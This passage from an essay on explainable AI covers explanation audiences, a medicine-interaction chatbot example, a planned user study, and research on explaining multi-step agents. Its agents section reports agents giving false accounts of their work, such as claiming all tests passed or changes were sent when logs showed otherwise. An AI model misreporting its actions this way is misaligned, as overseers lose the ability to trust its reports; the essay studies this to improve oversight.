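Biecek and Samek see two cultures in the field, which they call BLUE XAI and RED XAI. BLUE XAI serves customers, patients and citizens, and its letters come from "responsiBle", "Legal", "trUst" and "Ethics". RED XAI serves developers and stands for "Research", "Explore" and "Debug". The colours also refer to computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

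One method rarely serves both groups because they need different amounts of detail. A customer reads one explanation after a decision and needs it to be simple, while a developer may examine thousands, mostly during training, and can cope with complicated ones. Biecek and Samek recommend giving developers several explanations at once, since each method shows a different aspect of the model. In their example, four charts together show the role of a player's age in a model that estimates the value of footballers. Four charts about income would probably leave a refused loan applicant more confused.

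They also object to reviewers who expect a user study for every new method. If only developers will see an explanation, the general public's reactions are irrelevant, and testing a tool for expert radiologists on medical students could give misleading results. This objection is compatible with the checklist's demand for tests on people, because those people can be developers. For example, researchers can test a debugging tool by planting faults in a model and comparing how many faults developers find with and without the tool.

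The division's one serious weakness is that Biecek and Samek list faithfulness among the requirements for explanations for developers, but list only simplicity and ease of understanding for customers. A refused applicant needs a faithful explanation at least as much as an engineer does, because the applicant usually has no other way to find out what happened.

Two groups are also too few for many purposes. Biecek and Samek chose two to keep the idea memorable, and accept that some uses fit neither. One example is a doctor using a model's advice to treat a patient. Martens and colleagues distinguish more groups, including managers, regulators and auditors, and note that an explanation simple enough for users may not satisfy a regulator.

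### What five audiences can expect

The table separates five audiences. Most of its evidence comes from studies described earlier, but one entry for developers needs explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that models can learn from tens of thousands of examples to describe their internal features. A model trained to describe itself generally did better than a different model trained to describe it, even a more capable one. However, the examples came from existing interpretability methods, so a model may also learn those methods' mistakes.

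| Audience and question | Explanation available now | Evidence for it | What nobody should promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user: "Can I believe this answer?" | Links to sources, and warnings beside doubtful claims | Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points in the experiment by Kim and colleagues | That a fluent reason makes an answer more likely to be right |
| Domain expert: "What supports each option?" | Evidence for and against each option | People judged house prices better with it in the study by Le and colleagues, but they were not experts | That experts will notice when a model is biased |
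| Developer: "What caused this error, and can I fix it?" | Experiments on the network, chains of thought, and descriptions of internal features | Changing "Texas" features to "California" ones changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento | A complete account of a large model, or proof that it has no hidden faults |
| Auditor: "Are the stated reasons true, and does the model treat groups equally?" | The results of running cases again with one fact changed | Each run shows directly whether the decision changes | That the audit has found every influence |
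| Person affected by a decision: "Why did this happen to me, and what can I do?" | A change that would have reversed the decision, which someone has checked | The organisation can confirm it by running the case again | That it is the only reason, or that the same change will work next year |

Some of these limits follow from how people read explanations. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who sees that a model's prediction about a defendant depended mainly on unstable employment, a lack of community support and a criminal record. The list is accurate, and the model predicted a *low* risk of reoffending, but the judge mistakes the factors for reasons to expect another crime and rejects a plea agreement.

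### A question about two medicines

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, which reduces blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that this is fine at the normal dose. This is wrong, because taking the two together increases the risk of serious bleeding.

The patient needs something they can check. The chatbot could quote the sentence about blood thinners from the ibuprofen leaflet, link to it, and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A paragraph on how ibuprofen relieves pain would make the answer more persuasive without helping the patient spot the mistake.

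A pharmacist can use more detail, such as which facts about the patient the chatbot had and which it lacked. The pharmacist could also see arguments for and against the drug combination, and how often colleagues had rejected the chatbot's advice on blood thinners.

The developer wants to know where the error arose. If the chatbot found the leaflet, the developer can delete passages from the prompt to see which one changed the answer. If it didn't, the developer can add the leaflet and ask again. The developer might then improve the search or block such answers until the chatbot has consulted an approved database. Moshkovitz and colleagues want designers to specify who may make each kind of change. Here the pharmacist might be allowed to add a rule about warfarin but not to retrain the model.

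An auditor should look beyond this conversation and test the chatbot on a list of 500 pairs of medicines whose interactions are known, asking about each pair several times with brand names, generic names and common misspellings. This would show how often the chatbot misses a dangerous pair and whether the wording matters. This test is close to the verification that Afroogh and colleagues prefer to explanation, but comparing the wordings also helps explain the errors.

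If the patient takes the ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice and bleeds, they need a record of the question, the answer, any warning on the screen, and the documents the chatbot used, as well as a link to the leaflet. A company can promise in advance to provide this record, but it can't promise to identify everything in the training data that contributed to the error.

### An experiment that could show an explanation to be worthless

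Suppose the company wants to add the chatbot's own reasons to its answers about medicines. It could test these reasons on adults who regularly take at least one medicine, using 40 questions for which pharmacists have agreed on the correct answers. The chatbot's answers should be right for 20 questions and wrong for 20. Each participant sees one answer and judges whether it is right.

The researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. The first sees only the answer, and the second also sees the chatbot's reasons. The third sees the answer with a placebo, a text as long as the reasons that describes the two medicines but gives no reason for the answer. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether any benefit comes from the content of the reasons or just from having more to read.

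The main outcome is the share of correct judgments. Because exactly half the chatbot's answers are right, this share can rise only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers must also decide how large a benefit would be worth having. Suppose they choose an increase from 60% to 70% correct. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

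(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 473 people.

Rounding up to 480 per group, for a total of 1,440, lets 12 people in each group judge each question. The company should call the reasons useful only if they beat both the placebo and the answer alone. If the reasons really are ten points better than each, the chance of detecting both differences is at least 80%.

A nonsignificant result would not prove the reasons worthless, because the study might have missed a benefit by chance. The researchers should therefore agree beforehand to reject the reasons if the 95% confidence interval for their advantage over the placebo lies entirely below ten points. With 480 people in each group, that interval would extend about 6.2 points on either side of the estimate. If the reasons add nothing to the placebo, the researchers would have a nearly 90% chance of rejecting them.

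The calculation assumes that the reasons help about equally on every question. If they help on some and do harm on others, the researchers would need more questions as well as more people. Smaller benefits also take many more people to detect, almost 2,000 per group for an increase from 60% to 65%. The company should separately report how often people accepted wrong answers that called a dangerous combination safe, because those mistakes do the most harm. It should also tell all participants the correct answer before they leave.

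Participants could then predict what the chatbot would say if asked about paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, as in Hong and Roth's study. If the reasons improved these predictions but not the main outcome, they would be somewhat useful to people studying the chatbot but not to patients.

### Agents that take many steps

The chatbot in this example might be an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search or a file editor. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an explanation of an agent has to cover its sequence of actions as well as its final text. Software usually keeps a log of these actions, listing each tool used, its input and its result.

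A log can show that the agent opened the ibuprofen leaflet but never looked up warfarin. It does not show why the agent skipped warfarin, what it would have done with different search results, or whether its conclusion was correct. To find out whether the omission caused the error, the developer would have to supply the warfarin page and run the agent again, preferably several times.

Users tend to read the agent's own summary instead of the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 real programming sessions and found that, on average, the summaries referred to 9.4% of the agents' actions. The figure is low partly because the study matched each claim to at most one action. A typical summary made four claims about a session of 59 actions, so it could not have covered more than about 7%.

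The false assurances they found are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had only searched through the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the logs for 36. They had not chosen these claims to be representative, so the overall rate could be quite different. The language model they used as an automatic checker accepted 66 of the same claims, which suggests that asking another model to check a summary is not yet reliable.

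*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to turn logs into explanations for ordinary users. The system splits the user's request into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acted as if it had met a requirement and whether anything in the log supports that. In the medicines example, one requirement would be to check for an interaction. If the agent answered without finding any evidence about interactions, the system would label that requirement "ungrounded". A language model then writes an explanation using only the structured report of these results.

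The researchers compared these reports with human annotators' reports for 32 logs. The system's reports matched 82% of the annotators' entries, while reports that a language model wrote in a single attempt matched 6%. The scoring was strict, counting an entry as wrong if it contained any error. Both methods also used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might have done better in a single attempt. Vineis and colleagues stress that their system can explain only what the log contains. They asked people to rate the explanations but did not test whether the explanations helped anyone catch an agent's mistakes.

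*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser and describes its steps. In the first study, participants and the agent together tried to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, the agent recorded that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

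The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Some people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Any explanation that describes a process without showing whether each step succeeded carries this risk.

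Other studies are more encouraging. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about ten recorded programming sessions, such as where an error had occurred. They were faster and more accurate with a visual display of the agent's steps than with its ordinary log. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), explanations of each step helped people describe what an agent had done and catch problems they would otherwise have overlooked. These results are compatible with the browser study, because it is easier to find an error when asked about it than to notice one unprompted.

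Links to sources also need more care when an agent has used a website. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that filters search results by location and sorts them by price. A user who follows the link may see the page without those settings and have to recreate them to check the answer. The agent should therefore save the page as it saw it. For the warfarin question, it should save the passage it relied on, because someone may later revise the leaflet.

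### Whether the agenda is too slow

Developers release new models every few months, and a careful study with 1,440 patients could take longer. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that explanation research must keep up, and that quick, imperfect methods help engineers now while work on foundations may take years. The objection has some force. Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, for example, and both already have newer versions.

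Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include goals and tests that researchers can apply to future methods. Mayne and colleagues' experiment supports this. Its datasets and score do not depend on a particular model, so researchers can repeat it for a new model. That takes about 70,000 short predictions (7,000 pairs, five predicting models, with and without explanations), which can be automated. The medicines study would take longer to repeat, but the company could reuse its questions and analysis plan.

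The reply is less convincing for tests that need people. The checklist allows automatic scores as substitutes if they track human performance, but they may not yet track it well enough. When Vineis and colleagues had a language model rate explanations of agents, it gave poor overall ratings to only 11 of the 33 that a human had rated poorly. A substitute that works for one model could also fail for the next if the new model makes different mistakes or explains them more persuasively.

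Companies could match the amount of testing to the risk. An engineer who tries a new debugging tool will soon find out whether it locates faults, and loses little if it doesn't. A patient who accepts a convincing but false reason for combining warfarin with ibuprofen may not discover the mistake until they bleed. For questions like that, the company could release the new model on time with links to the leaflets, and leave out the model's own reasons until they pass the test.
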